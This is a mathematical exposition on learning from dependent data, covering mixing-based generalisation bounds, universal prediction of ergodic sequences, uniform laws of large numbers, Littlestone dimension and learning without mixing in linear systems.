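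In their proof, Agarwal and Duchi consider the loss of $f_t$ on an observation $\tau$ steps after the last one used to train it. If the process is mixing, that observation is almost an independent draw from the stationary distribution, so the loss is almost an unbiased estimate of $R(f_t)$. The learner has replaced $f_t$ by then, but if the model changes slowly, the loss the learner computes at that step is close to the loss of $f_t$. Errors $\tau$ steps apart are nearly martingale differences, so they split the sequence into $\tau$ interleaved subsequences and apply Azuma–Hoeffding to each.

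Suppose that losses are convex and lie between 0 and $M$, and that the update at step $t$ changes the loss on any observation by at most $M/\sqrt t$. Then for any fixed model $f^*$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their bound for the averaged model $\bar f$ becomes

$$R(\bar f) - R(f^*) \le \frac{\text{regret}}{n} + M\Big[\frac{2(\tau-1)}{\sqrt n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{n}\ln\frac{\tau}{\delta}} + \phi(\tau) + \frac{2(\tau-1)}{n}\Big].$$

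Here $\phi(\tau)$ is twice the earlier φ coefficient, applied to a single future observation. A longer gap makes $\phi(\tau)$ smaller and the other terms larger. In the earlier weather model, $\phi(\tau) = 0.8^\tau$. With a million days, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the best gap is about 20 days and the bracket is about 0.08. For independent data, $\phi(1) = 0$, so the best gap is $\tau = 1$ and the bracket is about 0.005.

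Most of the sixteenfold difference comes from looseness in the bound, since this much dependence only triples the standard deviation of a fixed model's average loss. Slower mixing is a more serious problem. If $\phi(\tau)$ falls only like $1/\tau$, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of about three.

Agarwal and Duchi also show why it matters that a learner's models change slowly. Let each observation be +1 or −1. With probability 0.9 it copies the previous one, and otherwise a fair toss decides it. A model is a number $w$ between −1 and 1, and its loss is $w$ times the observation, so every fixed $w$ has expected loss zero. A learner that always plays the opposite of the last observation has an average loss of −0.9, so its regret is large and negative. A bound with only regret and vanishing terms would imply that the averaged model has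 an expected loss near −0.9, which no fixed model has. The learner's successive models do have an average conditional loss of −0.9, but only because each one reacts to the latest observation, and the averaged model can't do this.

### Predicting every ergodic sequence

A learner that keeps adapting can aim for a lower error rate than that of the best fixed model. Suppose a stationary ergodic process produces bits, and a forecaster guesses each bit from the earlier ones. Let $p_t$ be the probability that bit $t$ is 1 given the infinite past. Even a forecaster who knows $p_t$ errs with probability at least $\min(p_t, 1-p_t)$, and the expected value of this minimum is the optimal error rate $L^*$. For the weather model, $L^*$ is 0.1, the error rate of guessing that tomorrow will be like today.

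Paul Algoet proved that no forecaster's average number of mistakes can stay below $L^*$ in the long run. The proof combines two laws of large numbers. By the martingale law, the average number of mistakes approaches the average conditional probability of a mistake. The conditioning can include any information available before step $t$, even the infinite past. That probability is never below $\min(p_t, 1-p_t)$, whose average tends to $L^*$ by Birkhoff's theorem.

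Algoet also proved that some forecaster reaches $L^*$ for every stationary ergodic process. Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai (1999) gave a practical one in *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series*. It combines many simple forecasters, called experts. Expert $k$ looks up every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ bits and guesses the bit that followed most often. Each expert's weight falls exponentially with its mistakes, and the combined forecaster guesses 1 with probability equal to the weighted share of experts that guess 1. At steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, it resets the weights and admits more experts.

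On every sequence, with no assumption at all, the expected error rate of this forecaster is at most

$$2.01\sqrt{\frac{\log_2 n + 1}{n}}$$

above that of the best expert. For a million bits that is 0.009. The random guessing is essential, because an opponent who could foresee each guess could always produce the other bit. Ergodicity enters only in the last step, where Birkhoff's theorem shows that the frequencies used by expert $k$ converge to the true probabilities given the last $k$ bits. As $k$ grows, these approach the probabilities given the infinite past.

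*Nonparametric sequential prediction of stationary time series* (Györfi, 2009) extends the result to bounded real-valued series with squared error. Györfi notes that no schedule that fixes the memory length $k$ for each $n$ in advance works for all such processes, so the forecaster has to combine experts.

How quickly the forecaster approaches $L^*$ depends on the process. If each bit depends only on the previous $m$, the bound of Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai contains the term $2\sqrt{2^{m-1}\log n/n}$. For a million bits, this term is about 0.17 when $m = 10$ and exceeds 1 when $m = 20$. No rate holds for all ergodic processes. Yakowitz, Györfi and colleagues (1999), in *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences*, describe this as a consequence of dropping mixing assumptions.

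### Why averaging over time makes the difference

The forecaster's average number of mistakes reaches the optimum, but we might also want its estimated probability for the next bit to approach the true one at every step. Thomas Cover asked in 1975 whether any estimator can do this for all stationary ergodic binary processes. He also asked an easier version, where the bit to predict stays fixed and the estimator is given more and more of the bits before it. Morvai and Weiss (2007) recount the answers in *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series*. Donald Ornstein found an estimator for the fixed bit. David Bailey proved that none exists for the next bit, and Boris Ryabko later gave a simpler proof.

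*Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a full version of Ryabko's argument, which constructs, for any given estimator, a process on which that estimator fails. A hidden walker starts at state 0, moves to 1 and then to 2, and from there on either moves up one state or returns to 0, with equal probability. Each state has a bit attached, and the forecaster sees only the bits. States 0 and 1 show 0, and the even states from 2 upwards show 1. Whoever constructs the process chooses the bits of the odd states from 3 upwards.

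When the walker first reaches state $2k$, the bit of state $2k+1$ is still unobserved. If that bit is 1, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/2, and if it is 0, the probability is 0. The estimate of this probability must be made without knowing the bit. The constructor sets the bit to 0 if the estimate would usually be 1/4 or more, and to 1 otherwise, so the estimate is often wrong by at least 1/4. With probability at least 1/8, such errors occur infinitely often.

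The process on which an estimator fails depends on the estimator, but *Some limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes* (2011) notes that every estimator on an infinite list can fail on the same process. All computer programs fit on such a list, so there is one process on which every estimator that a computer can run fails.

The walker needs about $4^k$ steps to reach state $2k$ for the first time, so a million steps contain only about ten of these forced errors, which add almost nothing to an average. The probability of a forced error at step $n$ is roughly $0.7/n$, much like the lamp's $1/n$ probability of flashing. The estimate is almost certainly good at any particular late step, but forced errors keep occurring indefinitely.

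Bailey showed that the average error can be made to tend to zero for every process, not only this one. Take an estimator for a fixed bit whose error $e_i$, after seeing $i$ earlier bits, tends to zero as $i$ grows. Let $g_K$ be the largest of $e_K, e_{K+1}, \dots$. The expected value of $g_K$ then tends to zero as $K$ grows. Apply the estimator to each new bit in turn. From step $K$ onwards, each error is at most the value of $g_K$ at that point in the sequence, and by Birkhoff's theorem the average of those values tends to the expected value of $g_K$. This holds for every $K$, so the average error tends to zero.

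Convergence at every step is possible if the probability of the next bit depends continuously on the past, so that sufficiently distant bits hardly matter. Morvai and Weiss describe an estimator that achieves this, and its average error still tends to zero for all other stationary ergodic processes. An algorithm can also forecast only at moments it selects. An early scheme of this kind by Morvai converges for every stationary ergodic binary process, but the waiting times make it impractical. For fair coin tosses, they eventually grow roughly like the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and so on, in which each term is 2 raised to the power of the one before and the fifth term has 19,729 digits.

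## When does the model with the lowest average loss on a sequence also predict well?

A learner usually compares many models on the same data and keeps the one with the lowest average loss, which is called empirical risk minimisation. The martingale law does not cover a model chosen this way. In the earlier example of guessing 20 coin tosses, the procedure always finds a list of guesses that matches every toss, but that list has an expected error rate of 1/2 on 20 new tosses.

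### One law for every model at once

Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ and $\hat R_n(f)$ its average loss on $n$ observations. The largest gap between them over a class of models $\mathcal F$ is

$$G_n = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\hat R_n(f) - R(f)\big|.$$

The class obeys a uniform law of large numbers if $G_n$ tends to zero. Under an ordinary law, each model's gap tends to zero separately, but some models may need far more data than others. At every sample size, an infinite class may contain models whose gaps are still large, and choosing the model with the lowest average loss tends to select one of them.

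A uniform law is enough to make the search safe. Let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest average loss and $f^*$ the one with the lowest expected loss. Then

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \big[R(\hat f) - \hat R_n(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R_n(\hat f) - \hat R_n(f^*)\big] + \big[\hat R_n(f^*) - R(f^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat f$ has the lowest average loss. The other two are at most $G_n$ each, so $\hat f$ is at most $2G_n$ worse than the best model in the class. For independent data, *Sequential complexities and uniform martingale laws of large numbers* (Tewari, 2014) gives a bound of $G_n$ that holds on average over samples. The factor of 2 disappears because $f^*$ does not depend on the data, so its bracket averages zero.

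For a finite class of $K$ models and independent data, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model and add up the probabilities of failure. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$G_n \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.014 for one model, 0.023 for a thousand and 0.030 for a million. The bound depends on the number of models $K$ only through $\log K$. But if the class contains every list of guesses for $n$ tosses, then $K = 2^n$, and the bound stays above 0.58 however large $n$ is.

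A uniform law is sufficient for learning but not always necessary. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (Sridharan, 2012) constructs a problem with independent data where minimising the average loss fails, although a learner that adjusts its model step by step succeeds. As a simplified case, suppose each observation is a list of 100 million fair coin tosses, one per coordinate, and a model is a vector of length at most 1. Its loss is its length after we delete the coordinates that came up tails. The zero vector always has loss zero. After 20 observations, about 95 coordinates have come up tails every time. A vector of length 1 along one of them also has an average loss of zero, but its expected loss is 1/2. If the loss included a tiny bonus for non-zero vectors, such a vector would have the lowest average loss.

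### VC dimension

Most model classes in machine learning are infinite, at least in theory, so counting models does not work. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the models can label the $n$ observed inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if its models produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set it shatters.

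Threshold models on a line label a number 1 if it is above some $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. They can label a single number either way, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Models that label an interval 1 and everything outside it 0 have VC dimension 2, because they can label two different numbers in any way but can't label three increasing numbers 1, 0, 1.

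Norbert Sauer proved that a class with VC dimension $V$ produces at most $(n+1)^V$ labellings of $n$ inputs, for $n \ge V$. With $V = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is about $10^{40}$, compared with $10^{3010}$ conceivable labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that for independent observations the uniform law holds exactly when the logarithm of the number of labellings, divided by $n$, tends to zero. This ratio is at most about 0.009 in the example, while for the class of all lists of guesses it is 0.69 at every $n$.

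### Cutting the sequence into blocks

These results use independence, so the simplest way to extend them to a dependent sequence is to find nearly independent pieces inside it. *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994) did this for β-mixing data. The argument has three steps.

1. Cut the sequence into $2\mu$ blocks of $a$ observations each.
2. Keep every second block. A full block now separates each kept block from the next.
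3. Replace the kept blocks, one at a time, by independent copies with the same distribution inside the block. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(a)$, the β coefficient at gap $a$, and $\mu$ blocks need $\mu - 1$ replacements.

The classical theory then applies to the $\mu$ independent blocks, and the total cost is $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ in probability.

Suppose we have a million points and $\beta(a) = \exp(-a/50)$. If we divide the points into blocks of 1,000 and use every other block, we have 500 blocks separated by gaps of 1,000. The coefficient at that gap is $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion, so replacing these blocks with independent ones changes probabilities by at most about one in a million. The million points therefore count as 500 independent observations.

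Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, turned this into an explicit guarantee. They also use the blocks that Yu's argument sets aside. The average loss over the whole sequence is the mean of the averages over the two sets of blocks, so if the largest gap is too big for the whole, it is too big for at least one set. This only doubles the probability of failure. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

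$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + \mathcal R_\mu + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

The term $\mathcal R_\mu$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit noise. Give each of $\mu$ independent observations a random sign $\sigma_i$, either +1 or −1 by a fair toss, and look for the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

$$\mathcal R_\mu = E\Big[\sup_{f}\Big|\frac{2}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}\sigma_i\,\ell_i(f)\Big|\Big],$$

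where $\ell_i(f)$ is the loss of $f$ on observation $i$. This is about 1 for the class of all lists of guesses and near zero for a single model. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the data distribution, and an analyst can estimate it by drawing random signs. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a second bound that uses such an estimate, from points spaced $2a$ apart, at the price of a last term roughly three times as large.

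For classifiers with VC dimension 10, standard theory bounds the noise-fitting term by $\sqrt{2V\ln(e\mu/V)/\mu}$. With 500 blocks and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.44, and the last term adds 0.06. The bound therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most 50 percentage points above the average error, which is useless. With a million independent points, the bound would be 1.7 percentage points.

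Shortening the blocks to 625 raises $\mu$ to 800 and lowers the total only from 0.50 to 0.42. Blocks of 500 would use up 0.09 of probability, more than the 0.05 available, so there would be no guarantee.

Much of this reduction in effective sample size comes from the method. If the correlation between losses $k$ steps apart is also $\exp(-k/50)$, the average loss of a fixed model is as precise as an average over about 10,000 independent points. Each block of 1,000 is then worth about ten independent observations, but it adds only one to the sample size used in the argument.

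### How slowly may the dependence fade?

When β falls exponentially, the blocks need to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. In the example, going from a million points to a billion lengthens the blocks from 625 to about 960. Slower mixing requires longer blocks. Yu proved that if β falls slightly faster than $n^{-s}$, the largest gap over a class of finite VC dimension falls like $n^{-s/(1+s)}$. With $s = 1/2$ this is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the gap takes eight times as much data. With $s = 1$ it is $n^{-1/2}$, the rate for independent data, and faster mixing can't improve on that.

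Recent versions of the argument cover more realistic models. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh, 2026) allows losses without an upper limit if extreme values are rare enough. In its theorem, the analyst chooses the effective sample size. A larger value shrinks the terms for noise and for the size of the class, but it leaves shorter gaps and so increases the term for dependence. For a wide range of regression models, including single-layer neural networks, the model with the lowest average squared error approaches the best in its class at the classical rate, with the effective sample size in place of the number of observations. *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (Hang, Feng and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern under several other mixing conditions.

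All these guarantees need a bound on the mixing coefficients, which an analyst rarely has. Cosma Shalizi raises this objection to an early extension by Ron Meir in the annotated bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009). The bibliography also lists his later work with Daniel McDonald and Mark Schervish on estimating β from data. No such estimate can rule out a rare switch, like the swap of coins once in a billion steps, unless the analyst assumes that such switches don't happen.

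For their bounds, Amorino and colleagues measure the chosen model's loss on a fresh draw from the stationary distribution, independent of the training data. Its loss on the next observation of the same sequence may be quite different.

### Ergodicity alone

If we don't need a rate of convergence, we can drop the mixing assumption altogether. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform Convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes Under Ergodic Sampling*, proved that for every stationary ergodic process and every countable class of sets with finite VC dimension, the frequencies of the sets converge uniformly to their probabilities, with probability one. The theorem covers error rates because a binary classifier's errors form a set of input–label pairs, and these error sets have the same VC dimension as the classifiers. Adams and Nobel extend the result to bounded real-valued functions under a similar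 condition.

Adams and Nobel's proof can't split the sequence into nearly independent blocks, because an ergodic process may not have any. They assume that the uniform law fails and show that the class then shatters finite sets of points of every size. By Birkhoff's theorem, the frequency of each individual set in the class converges to its probability. If some sets still have frequencies far from their probabilities at very late times, they must differ from the sets whose frequencies are already close. Adams and Nobel use this to pick sets one after another that overlap in every possible way.

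Such overlaps produce shattered points. Suppose four sets, labeled $\varnothing$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$, overlap in every way. Choose a point $x_1$ that lies only in the sets labeled $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$, and a point $x_2$ that lies only in those labeled $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. The four sets then contain, in that order, neither point, $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone, and both, so they shatter the two points. In the same way, $2^k$ sets that overlap in every way shatter $k$ points, so a class for which the uniform law fails has infinite VC dimension.

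The theorem gives no rate, and no rate can hold for every ergodic process, because even the frequency of a single set can converge arbitrarily slowly. For a finite class, the uniform law follows from convergence for each member, because the largest of finitely many gaps tends to zero if each of them does. Neural networks of a fixed size with fixed-precision parameters form a finite class, so the law holds for them on every ergodic process, but this does not bound the amount of data required.

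### Why the class must be countable

Adams and Nobel show that the theorem can fail for uncountable classes. Their example is a process that starts at a random point on a circle of circumference 1 and moves the same irrational distance around it at each step, say $\sqrt2 - 1$. This process is stationary and ergodic. For each point $x$ on the circle, let $C_x$ be the set of all points that the rotation reaches from $x$, forwards or backwards.

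Two such sets are either identical or disjoint. If two points lie in the same set, no set contains only one of them, and if they lie in different sets, no set contains both. So the class cannot shatter two points, and its VC dimension is 1. Each set is countable, so a random point on the circle falls in it with probability zero. But the whole sequence lies in the set that contains its starting point, so that set has frequency 1, and the largest gap between frequency and probability is 1 at every $n$.

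The same class causes no trouble when the points on the circle are random and independent. Almost surely, each set contains at most one of the $n$ observations, so the largest gap is $1/n$.

The example also shows that counting labellings is not enough for dependent data. The class produces only two labellings on the rotating sequence, all 1s or all 0s, so it easily meets the condition of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, but the uniform law still fails. Nobel had shown earlier that this condition does not guarantee uniform convergence for ergodic processes.

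Classes like this one are unlikely in practice. The theorem extends to an uncountable class if countably many of its members approximate the rest so well that the largest gap among them is nearly as big as the largest gap in the whole class. Thresholds on a line meet this requirement, because a threshold at a rational number can be as close as we like to any other threshold.

### No learner succeeds on every ergodic process

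Nobel (1999), in *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes*, proved that no learner is consistent for every stationary ergodic process, whether it predicts a number between 0 and 1 or a yes-or-no label. A learner is consistent if its expected loss tends to the lowest that any function of the input can achieve.

The two theorems are compatible because Adams and Nobel only require the learner to approach the best model in a fixed class of finite VC dimension, whereas Nobel's 1999 theorem requires it to approach the best of all functions. No class of finite VC dimension comes close to every function, so to meet the second requirement the learner has to enlarge its class as data accumulate. It can do so safely only once the largest gap over the current class is small. For independent data, a formula gives the sample size needed for this. No such formula exists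 for ergodic processes, and any schedule for enlarging the class is too fast for some process.

Nobel's theorem is also compatible with the forecaster of Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai, which reaches the optimal error rate on every stationary ergodic sequence of bits. That forecaster keeps learning, and its score is an average over time. Nobel requires a single function, fitted to the first $n$ observations, to have expected loss close to the optimum whenever $n$ is large.

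Restricting the functions makes consistency possible again. Yakowitz and colleagues gave a method that recovers the relation between input and output from any stationary ergodic sequence if the relation is Lipschitz, meaning its steepness stays below some limit.

### Regularisation has to fit the process

Steinwart and colleagues located the difficulty precisely for support vector machines. These choose the function $f$ that minimises

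$$\lambda\|f\|^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big),$$

where $L$ is a convex loss and $\|f\|$ is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, called regularisation. A large $\lambda$ keeps the function simple. As data accumulate, $\lambda$ has to shrink towards zero so that the function can become more complicated.

They proved that if a process obeys a law of large numbers for events, some schedule of $\lambda$ makes the support vector machine consistent, given a sufficiently rich space of functions. The process doesn't have to be stationary, and the expected loss is then taken under the stationary mean. The proof only needs the ordinary law to hold for each of many fixed functions. Roughly, for any given $\lambda$ a finite list of functions approximates all the candidates, and once the averages for every function on the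 list are close to their limits, $\lambda$ can drop to its next value.

How long this takes depends on the process. Nobel's theorem shows that no single schedule works for all processes, and that no method can find a suitable one from the data in every case. But if the analyst knows that the α coefficients fall at least as fast as some power of the gap, they can fix a suitable schedule in advance.

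### When is learning possible at all?

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asked which processes allow at least one learner to succeed. In his setting, an unknown function determines the label of each input without noise. The learner sees the first $n$ inputs with their labels, and it succeeds if its average loss on the rest of the sequence tends to zero as $n$ grows, whatever the unknown function is.

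Learning in this sense is possible exactly when, for every sequence of input sets $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$ with no input common to all of them, the expected long-run share of observations that fall in $A_k$ tends to zero as $k$ grows. (If the share never settles, the condition uses the highest level to which it keeps returning.) Equivalently, however the inputs are divided into countably many regions, the share of future observations that fall in regions the learner has not yet seen must tend to zero as the learner sees more data.

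The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … fails the condition because every future input is new. Every stationary process meets it. So do some processes whose frequencies never converge, such as the source that produces alternating runs of 0s and 1s, each run twice as long as the last. That source has only two possible inputs, so a learner that has seen both has nothing left to learn.

Hanneke's positive result covers all stationary processes, while Nobel's theorem shows that no single learner succeeds on all ergodic ones. The main difference is that Nobel's setting allows noise, so the input need not determine the label. Hanneke's condition also guarantees only that each process satisfying it has some learner that succeeds on it. A single learner can succeed on all these processes if it may keep adjusting its model to new inputs after the labels stop. If it must freeze its model after $n$ observations,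 no single learner succeeds on all of them, at least when the inputs can take any real value.

A learner that continues to see labels can predict well on more processes than a frozen model can. Suppose the inputs come in runs of doubling length, and each run repeats a value never seen before. Once a model is frozen, the inputs in every later run are new to it. A learner that sees each label after predicting it errs at most once per run, or about 20 times in the first million steps.

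No statistical test can reliably decide from data whether a process meets Hanneke's condition, so in practice it remains an assumption.

### Arbitrary dependence and the binary search

The martingale law holds for any process, so we might hope for a uniform version, in which the largest gap between average loss and average conditional loss over all models in the class would tend to zero.

For a finite class this works, because we can add up the failure probabilities from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality just as we do with Hoeffding's. For infinite classes, finite VC dimension is not enough. Rakhlin and Sridharan show this with a binary search in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*. The version here adds labels to make it easier to follow. The models are the thresholds between 0 and 1. The first input is 0.5, and a fair coin decides its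 label. If the label is 1, the next input is 0.25. If it is 0, the next input is 0.75. Each later input is the midpoint of the range of thresholds that agree with every label so far.

| Step | Input | Label from the coin | Thresholds that fit all labels so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 1 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

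Here a threshold of 0.4 fits all four labels. The range of thresholds that fit halves at each step but never becomes empty, so after any number of steps some threshold has an average error of zero. But each label is a fair coin toss made after the input is fixed, so every threshold has a conditional error of 1/2 at every step, and the largest gap stays at 1/2.

If the inputs were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with the same fair-coin labels, the best threshold would be wrong on about 49.2% of 10,000 observations. The VC dimension is 1 in both cases, but in the binary search each input depends on the earlier labels.

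### Sequential complexity

The right measure for arbitrary dependence has to allow for inputs chosen in this way. Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined shattering for a fixed set of inputs, and in 1988 Nick Littlestone defined a version for a tree of inputs. The first input is at the root, and the label given to each input determines the next input. A class shatters the tree if, for every path of labels from the root, some model in the class gives those labels to the inputs on the path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

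Thresholds shatter the binary-search tree at any depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite. If the threshold can take only 1,024 positions, the dimension is 10. The Littlestone dimension is always at least the VC dimension, because any shattered set of inputs gives a shattered tree that uses the same input at every node of a level.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2015), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, rebuilt the classical theory on such trees. Their sequential Rademacher complexity is

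$$\mathcal R^{\text{seq}}_n = \sup_{z}\; E\Big[\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon_t\, f\big(z_t(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

The $\varepsilon_t$ are random signs, and $z$ is a tree that picks each input according to the earlier signs. The outer supremum is over all such trees. For any process, the expected largest gap is at most twice this quantity. For yes-or-no models, the uniform martingale law holds for all processes exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. For bounded real-valued models, Tewari lists four equivalent properties: the uniform martingale law holds, the sequential complexity tends to zero, a version of the Littlestone dimension that ignores differences below a given size is finite for every size, and some online learner has regret per step under squared loss that tends to zero.

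For a class of finite Littlestone dimension $d$, the lowest regret per step that a learner can guarantee on every sequence lies between constant multiples of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) removed the logarithm from the upper bound.

Thresholds fail because they jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. Rakhlin and Sridharan point out that a ramp, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, avoids the problem. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, the binary search stops working after about seven steps, because from then on the inputs lie within 0.01 of each other and keep converging. Any such ramp gives nearly the same output to all the later inputs, so it can't follow their random labels. In many cases of interest, the sequential complexity is of the same order as the ordinary one, and arbitrary dependence then makes only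 a constant-factor difference.

The binary search is also a worst case. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, argue that real data are neither independent draws nor the choices of an opponent who always picks the worst instance. If each input were randomly shifted by up to 0.001, the search could no longer place inputs precisely enough after about ten steps, and soon no threshold would fit every label.

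Predicting at each step with the model that has the lowest average loss so far can fail even where the uniform martingale law holds, and Tewari notes that this strategy has no good regret guarantee. Suppose one model always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the learner uses the second whenever they are tied. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … the learner is wrong at every step, though each model is wrong only half the time. The uniform law holds exactly here because the sequence is predetermined, so every loss equals its conditional loss.

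## Does dependence always slow learning, and does shuffling help?

Blocking arguments give a standard rate for dependent data, which is the bound for independent data with the sample size divided by the mixing time $\tau$. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps until a process's starting state has little effect on its current state. For a Markov chain, *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the first step at which, whatever the starting state, the probability of every event is within 1/4 of its long-run value. The mixing time of the earlier weather model is four days. With a mixing time of 1,000 steps, a million observations count as about 1,000 independent ones.

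The standard rate is a guarantee for the worst case. How much dependence really costs varies with the question, even within one series.

### One series, four prices

Take the autoregressive series $X_{t+1} = \varphi X_t + e_{t+1}$ with mean zero, $\varphi = 0.99$ and independent bell-curve noise $e_t$ of variance $\sigma^2$. We already know that 10,000 points locate its mean only as well as 50 independent points would. Suppose that we want to learn $\varphi$ instead. Least squares picks the number $\hat\varphi$ that minimises the sum of $(X_{t+1} - \hat\varphi X_t)^2$, which gives

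$$\hat\varphi = \frac{\sum_t X_tX_{t+1}}{\sum_t X_t^2}, \qquad \hat\varphi - \varphi = \frac{\sum_t X_t e_{t+1}}{\sum_t X_t^2}.$$

Each term $X_te_{t+1}$ in the numerator is a martingale difference, because the next noise value is independent of everything before it. The covariances between terms therefore vanish, and the numerator has variance $n\sigma^2 v$, where $v$ is the variance of $X_t$. The denominator is about $nv$, so $\hat\varphi$ has variance of about $\sigma^2/(nv)$. Since $v = \sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$, the standard error is

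$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi^2}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 points, the standard error of the estimated slope is 0.0014 when $\varphi = 0.99$ and 0.01 when $\varphi = 0$, so the error is seven times smaller for the strongly dependent series. Its noise is independent even though its inputs are not. Its inputs also vary more, which makes the slope easier to estimate. The effects of old shocks accumulate until the standard deviation of $X_t$ is seven times that of the noise.

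Dependence does affect the denominator, since the 10,000 squares estimate the variance of $X_t$ only as accurately as 100 independent squares would. But a rough value is good enough, because a typical error of 14% in the denominator only moves the standard error between about 0.0012 and 0.0016.

Forecasting with $\hat\varphi$ instead of $\varphi$ adds $(\hat\varphi-\varphi)^2v$ to the expected squared error of the next forecast. On average this is $\sigma^2/n$, whatever the value of $\varphi$.

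| Quantity to learn | Worth of 10,000 points at $\varphi = 0.99$, in points at $\varphi = 0$ |
|---|---|
| Mean of the series | 50 |
| Variance of the series | 100 |
| Forecast of the next value | 10,000 |
| $\varphi$ itself | 500,000 |

### Learning without mixing

Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, proved the same pattern for systems with many coordinates. The state $X_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $X_{t+1} = AX_t + \eta_t$ for an unknown matrix $A$ and independent bell-curve noise $\eta_t$. They estimate $A$ by least squares from one trajectory. If the system is stable and the trajectory has a sufficiently large length $T$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most a constant times

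$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(d/\delta)}{T\,\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how far accumulated noise pushes the system in the direction where it pushes least. The size of the noise cancels, because louder noise also makes the states larger. In one dimension $\lambda$ is $1/(1-\varphi^2)$, which returns the calculation above. Up to logarithmic factors, no other method can do better.

Their theory also covers systems that never mix. When $\varphi = 1$, the series is a random walk with infinite mixing time, so the standard rate gives no guarantee. Yet the least-squares error falls like $1/T$, faster than the $1/\sqrt T$ rate for any stable series. For a one-dimensional series with $\varphi > 1$, which explodes, the error falls exponentially.

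*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) uses "learning without mixing" for any rate whose constant is far below the mixing time. It studies systems whose next state depends on the last $p$ states. A bound that depends on the mixing time would include a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$ or $p$, whichever is larger, where $\rho$ measures how much of its state the system keeps from one step to the next. That factor is 100 when $\rho = 0.99$ and $p = 10$, and the paper's rate does not include it.

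Linear systems are a special case, and Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extended the idea to general regression. Their model is $Y_t = f^*(X_t) + W_t$, where the noise $W_t$ is a martingale difference and the class of candidate functions contains $f^*$. (Learning theorists call this last assumption realizability.) The function $\hat f$ with the lowest average squared error on the data does at least as well there as $f^*$. Writing out the squares and cancelling gives

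$$\frac1n\sum_t\big(\hat f(X_t)-f^*(X_t)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac2n\sum_t W_t\big(\hat f(X_t)-f^*(X_t)\big).$$

The left side corresponds to the denominator in the estimate of $\varphi$, and the right side to the numerator. If any fixed function replaces $\hat f$ on the right, the terms are martingale differences, so dependence between the inputs does no harm there. Mixing does matter on the left, which is an average over the trajectory, but the proof only needs that average not to be far below its expected value.

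It could be far below if $\hat f$ and $f^*$ disagree only in some rare region that the trajectory has not reached. Ziemann and Tu exclude this with a condition called trajectory hypercontractivity, which requires that, for every candidate $f$, the mean fourth power of $f - f^*$ is at most a constant times its mean square raised to some power above 1. If the difference is 1 on a region of probability $p$ and 0 elsewhere, its mean fourth power and mean square both equal $p$, so it violates the condition when $p is small enough. In a Markov chain with finitely many states, no region is rarer than the rarest state, so the condition always holds.

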